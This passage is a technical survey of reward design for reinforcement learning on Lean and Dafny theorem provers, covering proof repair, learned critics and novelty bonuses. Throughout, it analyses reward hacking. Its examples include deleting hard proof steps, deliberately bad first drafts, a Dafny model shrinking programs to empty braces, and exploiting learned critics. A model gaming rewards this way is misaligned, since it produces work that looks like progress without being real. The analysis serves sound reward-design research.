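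*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to repair proofs as a separate task. In half of the reinforcement learning problems, the model writes a new proof, and in the other half it corrects a stored failed proof using the error message. The reward depends on whether Lean accepts the resulting proof, apart from a penalty for overlong responses. Lin and colleagues considered training on whole dialogues but found their early versions of this approach immature and harder to engineer.

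With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of repair raised the 8-billion-parameter model's miniF2F score from 84.6% to 86.7% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 88.1% to 90.4%. Repair also raised the larger model's PutnamBench total from 43 problems solved to 57. Without repair, that model needed 128 attempts per problem to reach about the same miniF2F score. Removing the error messages lowered the scores significantly, so the model was using the information in them.

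These comparisons test one trained model with and without repair, so they don't show how much the reward contributed. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of repair training. They trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model on a mixture of proofs and successful repairs, and another on a larger set of proofs alone. With 256 attempts per PutnamBench problem, the copy that could repair solved 104 problems, the other copy solved 44, and the original model solved 41. Part of the difference may come from Claude, which wrote the explanations in the initial repair data.

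### Longer dialogues with tools

The prover in Seed-Prover 1.5 can make up to 28 tool calls in a dialogue of up to 64,000 tokens. It submits lemmas to Lean one at a time and can reuse the accepted ones. It can also search Mathlib and run Python. ByteDance Seed gives it a reward of 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof and −1 otherwise, with no credit for lemmas or repaired errors.

Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from 15 to 10, and the average dialogue length fell from 28,000 to 17,000 tokens. The reward doesn't explicitly favour short dialogues, but a model that wastes fewer calls is less likely to run out of budget. Scores on 200 PutnamBench problems also rose, so the improvement extended beyond the training problems.

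The trained prover solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems. Its predecessor had solved 331 with a more elaborate search that took 18 days of processor time per problem. These results show that the outcome reward can work for long dialogues, but ByteDance Seed doesn't compare it with any other reward, so another might work better.

### How five errors can become one

An outcome reward ignores a repair that fixes four errors out of five. Counting errors would give credit for it, but the count can also fall when a proof gets worse. Take the theorem that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*. One way to prove it is to consider the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. Suppose the model's first draft does this but completes only the case of remainder 0, so Lean reports an error in each of the other five. The model could then revise the draft in several ways:

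| Revision | Errors | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Complete four more cases | 1 | Only one case remains |
| Delete the cases and call `omega` on the whole theorem | 1 | None, and the useful split is gone |
| Replace everything with `sorry` | 0, with a warning | None |

A reward for fewer errors gives the first two revisions the same score and `sorry` a higher one. If the program counts `sorry` as an error, all three revisions score the same. The deletion is much easier to write than four correct cases, so training would probably favour it.

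*LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses the error count more safely. While building training data, if every attempt at a theorem fails, it starts the repair from the attempt with the fewest errors. It keeps the resulting dialogue only if the final proof passes, so a misleading count can waste effort but can't lead to a reward.

### Grading errors by type

Some errors are much easier to fix than others. Li and colleagues measured how often their 32-billion-parameter model fixed each type on miniF2F problems that the original prover had failed to solve in 64 attempts:

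| Error | Share of all errors | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | 23.8% | 0.34% |
| `linarith` failed | 19.8% | 0.07% |
| `omega` failed | 10.9% | 0.12% |
| Unknown identifier | 1.9% | 1.38% |
| Failed to synthesize | 1.3% | 4.04% |

The tactic `linarith` proves inequalities by linear arithmetic, and it often fails because the proof is missing a mathematical idea. The error message "failed to synthesize" usually means Lean couldn't infer some background information, such as how to divide two objects of a given type. The model fixed such errors nearly 60 times as often as failures of `linarith`, but a simple count gives both the same weight.

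If harder-to-fix errors carry a larger penalty, the model could raise its reward without getting closer to a proof. It could replace a failed call to `linarith` with a call to a lemma that doesn't exist. Lean would then report an unknown identifier, an error the model fixes about 20 times as often. Li and colleagues avoid this risk by training the prover only on dialogues that end in an accepted proof.

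Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, did train with a graded reward. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove automatically that a program meets its specification. It had up to four attempts at each problem:

| Result of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Changes the specification or bypasses the verifier | −0.5 |
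| Has the wrong output format | −0.1 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 |
| Compiles but fails verification | 0.1 |
| Passes verification on attempt *t* | 0.75^(*t* − 1) |

The share of test problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, but the model hardly learned to repair failed attempts. In Tan's logs of 800 training dialogues, 558 began with a failed attempt, and the model recovered in only 14 of those. In 293 of the 558, its later attempts shrank to empty or nearly empty programs.

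In one case, the first attempt contained a real loop, but Dafny couldn't prove a claim about it. The second attempt was an empty pair of braces. Both compiled and failed verification, so both qualified for the same 0.1 reward. Replacing the loop with empty braces is much like deleting the case split in the Lean example. The reward can't fully explain this behavior, though, because the next two attempts contained even less, didn't compile and earned nothing. Tan's model also started without examples of successful repairs, which the Lean provers had, and Tan recommends adding them.

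### Why rewarding improvement favours a bad first draft

A reward for improvement also gives the model a reason to write a bad first draft, because the program measures improvement against that draft. With *c* = 0.1, a correct first proof earns 1, but a draft with 12 errors, all corrected later, earns 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. If the model leaves one of those errors and never proves the theorem, it still earns 1.1. Capping the bonus at 0.2 makes failed dialogues earn less than a proof, but a model that could prove the theorem on its first attempt still earns more by failing once on purpose.

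Rewarding each reduction in errors resembles potential-based shaping, with a potential of −*c* times the number of errors. But the starting potential depends on the model's first draft, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. Subtracting *c* for each error in that draft fixes this, but the rewards then add up to −*c* · *E*_T, where *E*_T is the final number of errors, and the model can still gain by deleting the parts of the proof that contain errors. Setting the final potential to zero removes this incentive, but leaves only the outcome reward.

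Using stored drafts, as Lin and colleagues do, would also prevent deliberate errors, since the model can't make a stored draft worse. If all the responses in a GRPO group start from the same draft, *E*₁ is the same for each and cancels when the program subtracts the group's average. The model would still gain reward by deleting difficult steps.

### The price of waiting for a proof

With an outcome reward for the whole dialogue, a proof earns 1 whether it comes on the first attempt or the last, so a deliberate mistake gains nothing and uses up an attempt. But GRPO usually assigns a single advantage to the whole dialogue, so a success reinforces the failed draft along with the repair. This didn't clearly harm first drafts in Ji and colleagues' experiments. After training, Kimina's first drafts were slightly better than the original model's, and DeepSeek's were almost the same. Tan gives smaller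 rewards for later successes, which adds an incentive to get the first draft right.

The outcome reward is still sparse on hard theorems. Suppose a first draft succeeds 1% of the time and the model then has three chances to repair it. The benefit depends on how often each repair works:

| Success rate per repair | Dialogue succeeds | All 8 dialogues fail |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.0% | 92% |
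| 0.1% | 1.3% | 90% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 57% |

If repairs rarely work, a dialogue may use up to four times as much compute as a single proof and produce almost no additional successes. Li and colleagues point out that repair beats a fresh attempt only if it is more likely to succeed. To make rewards less sparse, ByteDance Seed removes theorems that the model couldn't prove with any type of prompt before reinforcement learning. It keeps some that the model could prove only when given a summary of its earlier failures. This filtering leaves successful proofs for the outcome reward to reinforce, but it excludes the hardest theorems.

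The programs in Tan's experiment shrank, which is the closest observed case of a model discarding its work instead of repairing it. None of the Lean provers described here was reported to delete difficult steps to reduce its error count or to write bad first drafts on purpose. But none was trained with a reward for fewer errors or for improvement, so training gave them little incentive to do either.

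## Learned critics that estimate how close a proof is

A proof that still fails after repair may be one step from success or far from it, and Lean's error messages don't show which. A critic is a learned model that estimates this by taking a proof state and returning a score for how promising it is. Most provers with a critic use it during search to choose which partial proof to extend next. A designer could also reward the prover for reaching states with high scores, but a bad critic does much more harm as a reward than as a search guide.

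### What a critic predicts

The training labels usually come from past searches. Suppose a search starts at state *s*₀ and finds a proof in three tactics, passing through *s*₁ and *s*₂. It also tries another tactic at *s*₀, which leads to a state *d* that it never manages to prove. This gives the following labels for three common types of critic:

| What the critic predicts | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *d* |
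|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps remaining | 3 | 2 | 1 | No label |
| Preference between states | Below *s*₁ | Below *s*₂, above *d* | Above *s*₀ and *s*₁ | Below *s*₁ |

The labels for the first three states are sound because Lean accepted the proof. The 0 for *d* is a guess, since the state may be impossible to prove or the search may have run out of budget. A critic that counts steps can be trained without *d*, but then it gets no examples of dead ends. A critic trained on preferences learns only an order, so its scores have no fixed scale.

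### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, an early OpenAI prover for Metamath. At first, its search favoured goals reached by tactics to which the model assigned high probability. Polu and Sutskever then labelled every goal that past searches had visited, with P if the search had proved it and N if not, and trained the same model to predict the label. The predicted probability of P became the goal's score. When a tactic produces several subgoals, each must be proved, so GPT-f multiplies their scores. For example, two subgoals with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a combined score of 0.09.

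After two rounds of training, the larger model proved 47.2% of the validation theorems, compared with 43.2% for a version that also trained on newly found proofs but had no critic. But overfitting badly hurt the process. Polu and Sutskever suspect that the model came to overestimate its chances of proving the training theorems, which made its searches explore less and produced worse data for the next round.

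Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, dealt with the doubtful zeros. Their critic trains on 1 for a proved goal and 0 for a goal where every sampled tactic failed or led to another such goal. For a goal that remains undecided after many visits, the label is the search's own final estimate of its chances. They compared this with a critic trained on 0 for everything unproved, and with no critic at all:

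| Critic | Metamath test theorems | Mathematical identities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| 0 for every unproved goal | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| Search estimates for undecided goals | 57.4% | 78.1% |

On the identities, which were much harder than the prover's initial training examples, the prover did worse with the hard-label critic than with no critic. A likely reason is that early searches left many provable goals unproved, and the critic then steered later searches away from them.

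### Newer designs

AlphaProof's critic estimates how many more tactics a proof needs. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an open Lean prover with the same general design and 1.7 billion parameters. If a tactic leaves two subgoals that need 3 and 10 more tactics, REAP's search uses the larger number, 10. A state with an estimated *r* tactics left contributes 0.99^*r* to the search's choice between ordinary tactics, so 10 remaining tactics give 0.90 and 20 give 0.82. REAP's critic trains only on states from accepted proofs, so it can learn that a proof is long but sees no examples of states that can't be proved.

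The number of remaining proof steps is hard to predict exactly when many remain, so the critic in *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) predicts it in progressively narrower ranges. If the answer is 6 on a scale of 1 to 8, the critic first predicts 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. The search compares two states by their widest ranges first and uses the narrower ones to break ties. LeanProgress (2025) also predicts the number of remaining steps to guide a search.

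Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, train on preferences. Their pairs consist of an earlier and a later state on the same successful path, or a state on the path and a sibling that didn't lead to a proof. The usual loss for such a pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(V(s_{\text{better}})-V(s_{\text{worse}})\bigr)$$

where *V* is the critic's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows in the right direction.

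Wu and colleagues also used the critic to rank whole theorems, and kept the half of the unproved statements that looked easiest. Limiting attempts made sense because 98.5% of their processor time went to statements the prover never settled. But the training pairs they describe compare states within one search, so they don't directly teach the critic to compare different theorems. They also say they lack a stable way to measure a critic's quality, which makes critics hard to improve.

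*Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic Team, describes a prover that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. One large model proposes tactics and also serves as the critic that scores states. For any single goal, the search can try to prove either the goal or its negation, and a disproof gives the critic a reliable negative label. The critic trains on proved states and on nearby states that the search disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the search works on the one that looks hardest, because a single impossible subgoal makes the others irrelevant.

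For difficult problems, Aristotle also retrains on its own search records between attempts at the same theorem. The Harmonic Team reports that the retrained model solved problems that the original could not with the same search budget. The team doesn't separate the critic's contribution from that of better tactics.

### How much a critic helps a search

Five of these projects compared searches with and without a critic:

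| Prover | Test set | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, by Polu and Sutskever | Metamath validation | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| HyperTree, by Lample and colleagues | Metamath test | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| StepProver, by Wu and colleagues | miniF2F | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver, by Li and colleagues | miniF2F | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| REAP, by Wang and colleagues | miniF2F | 79.1% | 79.9% |

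The critic helped in every comparison, but not all of them isolate its effect. StepProver's higher score comes from running half the passes with the critic and half without it, and mixing two search methods might find more proofs even if neither is better. REAP proved only two more problems with its critic, 195 against 193, although the critic also shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5. Wang and colleagues turned the critic off only for the test, so the prover they tested without it had already learned from proofs found by searches that used a critic.

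Critics seem to help most with long proofs. On StepProver's training problems, proofs from ordinary best-first search averaged 1.66 steps, while those from critic-guided search averaged 4.44. HunyuanProver also found more deep proofs with its critic, though its search took extra steps on some of the easiest theorems.

The best argument against critics comes from ByteDance. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, used best-first search with no critic and reached 70.8% on miniF2F, higher than StepProver or HunyuanProver. Combining the proofs from several search settings brought this to 73.0%. The search ranks a partial proof of *L* tactics by the probabilities that the model gave those tactics:

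$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\ln p(a_t\mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}}$$

GPT-f's original ordering corresponds to α = 0, which penalizes long proofs. If every tactic has a probability of 50%, a four-tactic proof scores −2.8 and a sixteen-tactic proof scores −11.1. With α = 0.5 the scores are −1.4 and −2.8, and with α = 1 they are equal. Raising this exponent alone therefore lets the search go deeper, which is one of the main benefits of a critic.

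Xin and colleagues put the rest of their effort into the model that writes the tactics. In each round of expert iteration, they removed theorems that a simple search could already prove. They also trained the model to prefer tactics from accepted proofs over tactics that caused Lean errors at the same proof state. They argue that a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a prover could use those extra calls to generate more tactics instead.

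The BFS-Prover result shows that a prover can do well without a critic, but not that a critic wouldn't have helped BFS-Prover. The systems compared had different base models, training data and search budgets. The budgets were up to about 2.5 million sampled tactics per theorem for BFS-Prover, 4.9 million for StepProver and 1.9 million for HunyuanProver.

### Using a language model as the critic

A generative critic writes its assessment in words before giving a score. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a Lean proof state and a proposed next step in ordinary language, writes a critique, and gives marks from 1 to 5 for logic, fit with the proof state, and clarity.

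A whole-number mark loses information, because proposals worth 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4. The method instead takes the probability that the model gives to each possible mark and calculates the average:

$$E[R]=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\cdot P(i)$$

If the model gives a 40% probability to a mark of 3 and 60% to a mark of 4, the score is the weighted average, 3.6. The training loss is the ordinary loss for writing the critique plus a penalty based on the squared difference between this score and a human expert's mark.

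| Critic | Squared error, logic | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks read from the text | 0.485 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Separate numerical output, no critique | 0.312 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Average over the possible marks | 0.334 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

Each pair contains a correct proposal and a flawed one for the same proof state. The averaging method ranks the proposals best, but the critic with a separate numerical output has a slightly lower squared error. Ji and colleagues point out that ranking matters most for choosing the next step in a search, while squared error matters if reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

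The labels come from human experts who marked about 1,800 training examples, rather than from proof searches. The critic therefore learns which arguments look sound to an expert, but a sound argument may still be hard to turn into Lean tactics. Its score also depends on the critique it writes. At higher sampling temperatures the critique changed, and sometimes the score did too. Ji and colleagues haven't yet tested the critic in a proof search or in reinforcement learning.

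Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, did test a language-model critic in a search, without training it for the job. They search over plans in ordinary language. For each theorem, the search repeats these steps four times:

1. It selects a partial plan, balancing a high average reward against a low number of visits.
2. A model proposes four possible next subgoals.
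3. The critic rates each subgoal from 0 to 100 five times, and the program averages the ratings.
4. The prover writes two complete Lean proofs for each extended plan, and Lean checks them.
5. The reward for a subgoal is the critic's rating, divided by 100, plus the share of proofs that Lean accepts. The program adds it to the records of the earlier steps in the plan.

A subgoal with a rating of 80 and one accepted proof out of two gets 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The whole search uses 32 proof attempts, so Bodla and Yang compare it with 32 independent attempts by the same model. The other rows show what happens on miniF2F when the search uses only the critic's rating, or simply tries sixteen first subgoals with no guidance:

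| Method, 32 proof attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 75.2 ± 0.5% | 82.4 ± 0.6% |
| Sixteen subgoals, no guidance | 74.5 ± 0.3% | 81.7 ± 0.4% |
| Search guided by the critic only | 73.7 ± 0.7% | 81.6 ± 0.6% |
| Search guided by the critic and Lean | 77.1 ± 0.3% | 84.2 ± 0.5% |

With the critic alone, the search did slightly worse than independent attempts and no better than unguided subgoals. Doubling the number of attempts didn't change this. With Lean's results added, it beat independent attempts for both models. On PutnamBench, the combined search solved 26 problems with the Goedel model, compared with 18 for independent attempts. (With the DeepSeek model, an audit rejected some apparent solutions.)

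Bodla and Yang don't report a search guided only by Lean's results, so the critic may have contributed little or nothing to the gain. The best evidence that it matters is that the score changed when a different model served as critic. When Goedel proposed subgoals and wrote proofs, the score was 84.2% with Goedel as critic, 86.1% with DeepSeek and 82.7% with Kimina-Prover. When DeepSeek both proposed the subgoals and rated them, the score fell to 80.9%. This may be because a model overrates its own suggestions, but no experiment tested that.

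Each of the critic's ratings is at most three tokens long, so its calls accounted for only about 2% of the tokens in the search with Goedel. Doubling the number of model calls therefore need not come close to doubling the number of tokens.

### Why a critic is riskier as a reward

When a critic only guides a search, its mistakes waste computation. A search limited to 1,000 states may use 200 of them on a dead end that the critic overrated and miss a proof as a result. It can't count a failed attempt as a success, because Lean still checks the final proof. The waste can carry over into training, as with GPT-f's overfitting, because the prover learns only from the proofs that its searches find, though those proofs are still valid.

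When a critic's scores are used as the reward, the prover is trained to reach states that score highly, even if the scores are wrong. Suppose all eight attempts at a theorem fail. The critic scores the final states of seven at 0.1, but wrongly scores the eighth, a dead end, at 0.6. GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would the only accepted proof among eight attempts. The prover then reaches that dead end more often and goes on to find other states that the critic overrates. These states are increasingly unlike the critic's training data, so its scores become less reliable as the prover comes to depend on them.

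### Rewarding the change in a critic's score

A designer can reward a tactic for raising the estimated chance of success instead of rewarding the score itself. If a tactic leads from state *s* to state *s′*, it earns

$$V(s')-V(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping with the critic's score as the potential, and it could fix the main weakness of rewarding error-free tactics. The tactic `generalize 3 = x`, which made 2 + 3 = 5 unprovable, would get −0.9 if *V* fell from 0.9 to 0 after it. The useless special cases in the failed IMO proof would each get about 0.

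With a perfect critic, these rewards would average 0 over the tactics that the prover normally tries at a state, because *V*(*s*) is already the average chance of success after those tactics. A tactic would earn a positive reward only if it led to a better chance than that average.

Suppose the critic scores the current state 0.2 and a dead end 0.6. Entering the dead end then earns a reward of 0.4. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt stops, as the shaping theorem requires, the attempt later loses the 0.6. But a training method that credits each tactic only with its own change in *V* still reinforces the tactic that entered the dead end and penalizes whichever tactic came last.

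Crediting each tactic with all the rewards that follow it solves this problem. The later scores cancel, as usual with potential-based shaping, so with an outcome reward of *R*, a tactic chosen at state *s*ₜ gets *R* − *V*(*s*ₜ). Since *V*(*s*ₜ) doesn't depend on which tactic the prover chooses there, the critic can no longer favour a bad one. It can still make training less noisy, because the prover gets less credit for succeeding from an easy state than from a hard one. But if every attempt fails, *R* is always 0 and the critic no longer helps to identify the better tactics. To use the critic's information about failed proofs, the designer has to accept its errors.

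A critic that changes during training causes another problem. Suppose *V* gives a state 0.6 when the prover enters it, but an updated critic gives it 0.3 when the prover leaves. The attempt gains 0.6 and loses only 0.3, so it ends up with a reward of 0.3 without making progress. Using one frozen copy of the critic for all attempts in a group avoids this.

The frozen copy of the critic soon needs updating, because a state's chance of leading to a proof depends on the prover. A state that led to a proof 5% of the time last week may do so 50% of the time after more training. Retraining can also correct overrated states if new searches from those states provide labels. Critics trained on preferences also need their scores normalized, because the scale is arbitrary and the same step could give a *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*) of 0.4 or 40.

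### Has anyone measured over-optimisation?

A model over-optimises a critic when training raises the critic's scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. No study of formal proving appears to have measured this directly. The five provers in the table learn their tactics from accepted proofs, not from the critic's scores. ProD-RL does weight its training examples by a learned estimate of whether the lemmas can be proved, but Dong and colleagues don't report whether that estimate became less accurate as the prover trained on it.

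The direct evidence that models exploit learned rewards comes from outside formal theorem proving. Bodla and Yang cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, for the finding that language models learn to exploit weaknesses in such rewards. When models writing mathematics in ordinary language were rewarded for the text before the first error, which a learned model located, they began splitting their reasoning into tiny steps.

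REAP shows a similar problem in Lean, though the weakness was in the quantity the critic predicts, not in the critic's accuracy. Wang and colleagues count each action in the search as one unit of work, however much computation it requires. Late in training, the prover increasingly packed several operations into a single action. This lowered the count without reducing the computation, so even a perfectly accurate critic would have given those proofs a better score.

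## Bonuses for reaching new proof states

A critic needs training labels from past searches, and its scores can misdirect the search it guides. A designer can avoid both problems by rewarding the prover for reaching any proof state that is new to the search. This novelty bonus is meant to keep the prover from using its whole search budget on a few ideas, but it doesn't measure progress towards a proof.

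### Why searches repeat themselves

Some of the repetition comes from the model. Burton (*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, 2026) sampled up to 64 proofs per miniF2F theorem from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. On 49% of the theorems, every sampled proof opened with the same tactic. The model solved 42 of the 244 theorems with either 32 or 64 attempts per theorem. When Burton made most attempts start with a different tactic, the model solved 55 theorems with 16 attempts per theorem, instead of 38. Rewording the instructions did not change the total.

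These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model solved 50% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 17% in Burton's. Burton set a lower limit on proof length and used a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less varied. Burton blames reinforcement learning for the repetition, but the comparison model trained without reinforcement learning proved no theorems, so there were no successful strategies to compare.

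Lean adds more repetition, because different tactics can lead to the same state. *3D-Prover* (Lamont, Norrish and colleagues, 2024) found that about 75% of the tactics from ReProver, a small stepwise prover, caused errors on miniF2F, and that many of the others were equivalent. *LEAN-GitHub* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half of the intermediate states in another stepwise prover's long searches were duplicates. Many differed only in the names the model had chosen for hypotheses.

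### RMaxTS step by step

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, introduced RMaxTS, a tree search that uses a novelty bonus to decide where a whole-proof model should continue. Each round goes as follows:

1. The search starts at the root of the tree, which is the theorem's initial state. At each node, it either moves to a child or stops to expand the current node, depending on which choice has the highest score.
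2. The model reads the partial proof that leads to the chosen node, with the current proof state added as a comment, and writes the rest of the proof.
3. Lean checks the result. If it accepts the proof, the search ends. If not, the program discards everything from the first error onwards.
4. Each remaining tactic becomes a link in the tree, and the state after it becomes a node. Tactics that lead to the same state share a node.
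5. The round earns 1 if it added at least one new node and 0 if it added none. The program credits this reward to every choice made on the way down.

A round that adds ten nodes earns no larger bonus than a round that adds one. The bonus is the search's only reward until it finds a proof.

To score a choice that the search has made *N* times, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_N, the program calculates

$$\text{score}=\frac{W}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_{\text{all}}}{n}},\qquad W=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^{N-t}r_t,\qquad n=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}$$

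Here *n*_all is the sum of *n* over all the choices at that node. The first term is an average of past rewards, and the second favours choices the search has rarely tried. Xin and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward from 100 visits ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one.

This discounting matters because a branch runs out of new states. Suppose the search has visited branches A and B 200 times each. A produced a new state on each of its first 100 visits and none since, while B has produced one on 40% of its visits throughout. A's plain average is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, so the search would choose A. With discounting, A's average falls to 0.27, and the search chooses B.

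### What the ablations show

Xin and colleagues removed one part of RMaxTS at a time and tested each version on miniF2F:

| Method | 25,600 samples per problem | 102,400 samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs | 58.4 ± 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Tree search without the bonus | 58.2 ± 0.3% | 61.1% |
| Bonus without discounting | 58.6 ± 0.3% | 60.7% |
| No proof state in the prompt | 58.4 ± 0.3% | 61.1% |
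| Full RMaxTS | 59.6 ± 0.6% | 62.7% |

At the larger budget, RMaxTS solved four more problems than the same search without the bonus and six more than independent proofs. Those results have no error ranges, so chance could explain part of the gain. The bonus also did little without discounting or without the proof state in the prompt. At 3,200 samples per problem, RMaxTS and independent proofs scored almost the same (55.0% and 54.9%), so the method seems to help only after the model has run through its usual approaches.

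RMaxTS reached 63.5% on miniF2F with twice the larger budget and a mixture of two prompts. That was the best result in August 2024, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

### Later approaches to variety

Few later provers kept the bonus. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that later open provers, including Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, sometimes replaced explicit search with reasoning inside the model. BFS-Prover still used search but had no novelty bonus. *NanoProof* (2026) bases its search on AlphaProof's, with a critic and a reward that favours shallow proofs.

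*Aristotle* also uses a critic and a term that favours rarely tried actions. It merges matching states so the search doesn't explore them twice. The Harmonic Team found that including the tactics used so far in the prompt reduced circular paths.

Another option is to choose varied tactics in advance. Lamont and colleagues' system, 3D-Prover, has ReProver propose 64 tactics at each state but runs only a selection of them. A small model, trained on past attempts, represents each tactic as a vector that captures its likely effect in Lean. For two tactics with quality scores *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *s*, the chance of selecting the pair is proportional to

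$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two tactics, each of quality 1, with a similarity of 0.95 get a joint weight of about 0.10. Replacing one of them with a tactic of quality 0.6 that has a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the weight to 0.35. The weaker but more distinctive tactic is therefore the more likely choice.

| Tactics run per state | Most probable | Random | 3D-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4% | 19.0 ± 1.0% | 24.4 ± 0.2% |
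| 32 | 27.8% | 27.4 ± 0.3% | 28.2 ± 0.3% |

The gain on miniF2F was two percentage points with eight tactics and almost disappeared with 32, when the selection included half of the candidates. Variety alone wasn't enough, since eight random tactics produced more distinct responses from Lean on the validation problems than the eight most probable ones but led to fewer proofs. Selecting for different predicted effects also worked better than selecting for different wording (25.0% against 23.0% on the same problems).

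*Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) describes a search that varies its steps by sorting the possible ones into kinds, such as rewriting and contradiction, and taking one from each kind before taking a second from any. The search solved 50% of miniF2F without a language model, though Xu doesn't measure how much this ordering contributed.

### New states without end

A novelty bonus works only if new states represent new ideas, and Lean makes it easy to produce states that don't. Take the theorem that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, stated as `∀ n : ℤ, 6 ∣ n^3 - n`. A prover could continue any of these patterns indefinitely:

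| Tactics | States |
|---|---|
| `intro x1`, `revert x1`, `intro x2`, … | `6 ∣ x1^3 - x1`, later `6 ∣ x2^3 - x2`, … |
| `intro n`, then `have h1 : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`, `have h2 : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`, … | The same goal, with one more useless hypothesis each time |
| `intro n`, then `rw [← add_zero n]` repeatedly | `6 ∣ (n + 0)^3 - (n + 0)`, then `6 ∣ (n + 0 + 0)^3 - (n + 0 + 0)`, … |

If the program compares states as Lean prints them, each new ordering of the same terms earns a bonus. Rewriting *a* + *b* as *b* + *a* and back again earns less, because the second step returns to a state already recorded. But a goal with ten separate sums can be written in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a prover could still collect many bonuses by swapping the sums' terms one pair at a time.

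Discounting old rewards doesn't solve this problem, because a useless branch can keep producing new states indefinitely. If a useless branch earns the bonus on every visit and a useful one earns it on 40% of visits, the useful branch gets about 13 visits under the RMaxTS formula before its score falls permanently below the other's. Without discounting, it would get about 41 of 6,400 visits. RMaxTS would behave this badly only if the model reliably proposed useless steps, and Xin and colleagues don't report that it did.

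### Recognising equivalent states

Replacing names with standard ones before comparing states solves the renaming problem. *Tabled Typeclass Resolution* (2020) describes this for the part of Lean that infers background information. The program numbers variables in order of appearance, so `f ?X (g ?Y ?X)` and `f ?Y (g ?Z ?Y)` both become `f θ₀ (g θ₁ θ₀)`. It can then look up the result in an ordinary table. Wu and colleagues similarly modified Lean to rename hypotheses by the order in which it stores them.

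*Aristotle* treats two states as equivalent only if their variable names match. One advantage is that a tactic such as `exact ha` works in both states, whereas it would fail if the same hypothesis had another name in one of them. The rule causes some duplicated search, but without a novelty bonus the prover gets no reward for renaming variables.

Useless hypotheses are harder to handle. Xu's prover standardizes names but keeps states with different hypotheses separate, so `h1` and `h2` would each create a new state. A designer could compare only the goals, but then adding a useful intermediate fact would earn no bonus either. A compromise is to ignore any hypothesis that Lean can prove automatically without using other hypotheses, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

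Simplifying expressions before comparing them would remove the added zeros, but too much simplification can hide progress. Factoring *n*³ − *n* as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1) is a useful step toward proving that it is divisible by 3, because one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. A program that expands all products before comparing states would treat the factored goal as a duplicate of the original.

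No program can recognise every equivalence. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) explains that deciding whether two Lean statements are equivalent is, in general, as hard as proving arbitrary theorems. It therefore uses a narrower test, which found 1,747 redundant proofs among 286,264 statements in Lean's main libraries.

A bonus that shrinks with repetition can limit the damage from equivalences that the program misses. For example, one such bonus groups states by goal and gives 1/√*k* for the *k*th state in a group. A hundred useless hypotheses added with the same goal would then earn a total of about 19 instead of 100, while a few useful facts would still earn most of their full bonus. But if each useless state starts a new group, the bonus never shrinks because *k* is always 1.

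### From steering a search to training the model

When a novelty bonus only steers a search, the risk is limited, as it is with a critic. Rewarding states that only look new wastes some of that search's compute, but the kernel still checks every proof, and the search for the next theorem starts with a new tree. Some useless steps may end up in accepted proofs, but a program can remove them before the proofs are used as training data. *Aristotle*, for instance, shortens and simplifies proofs after each search.

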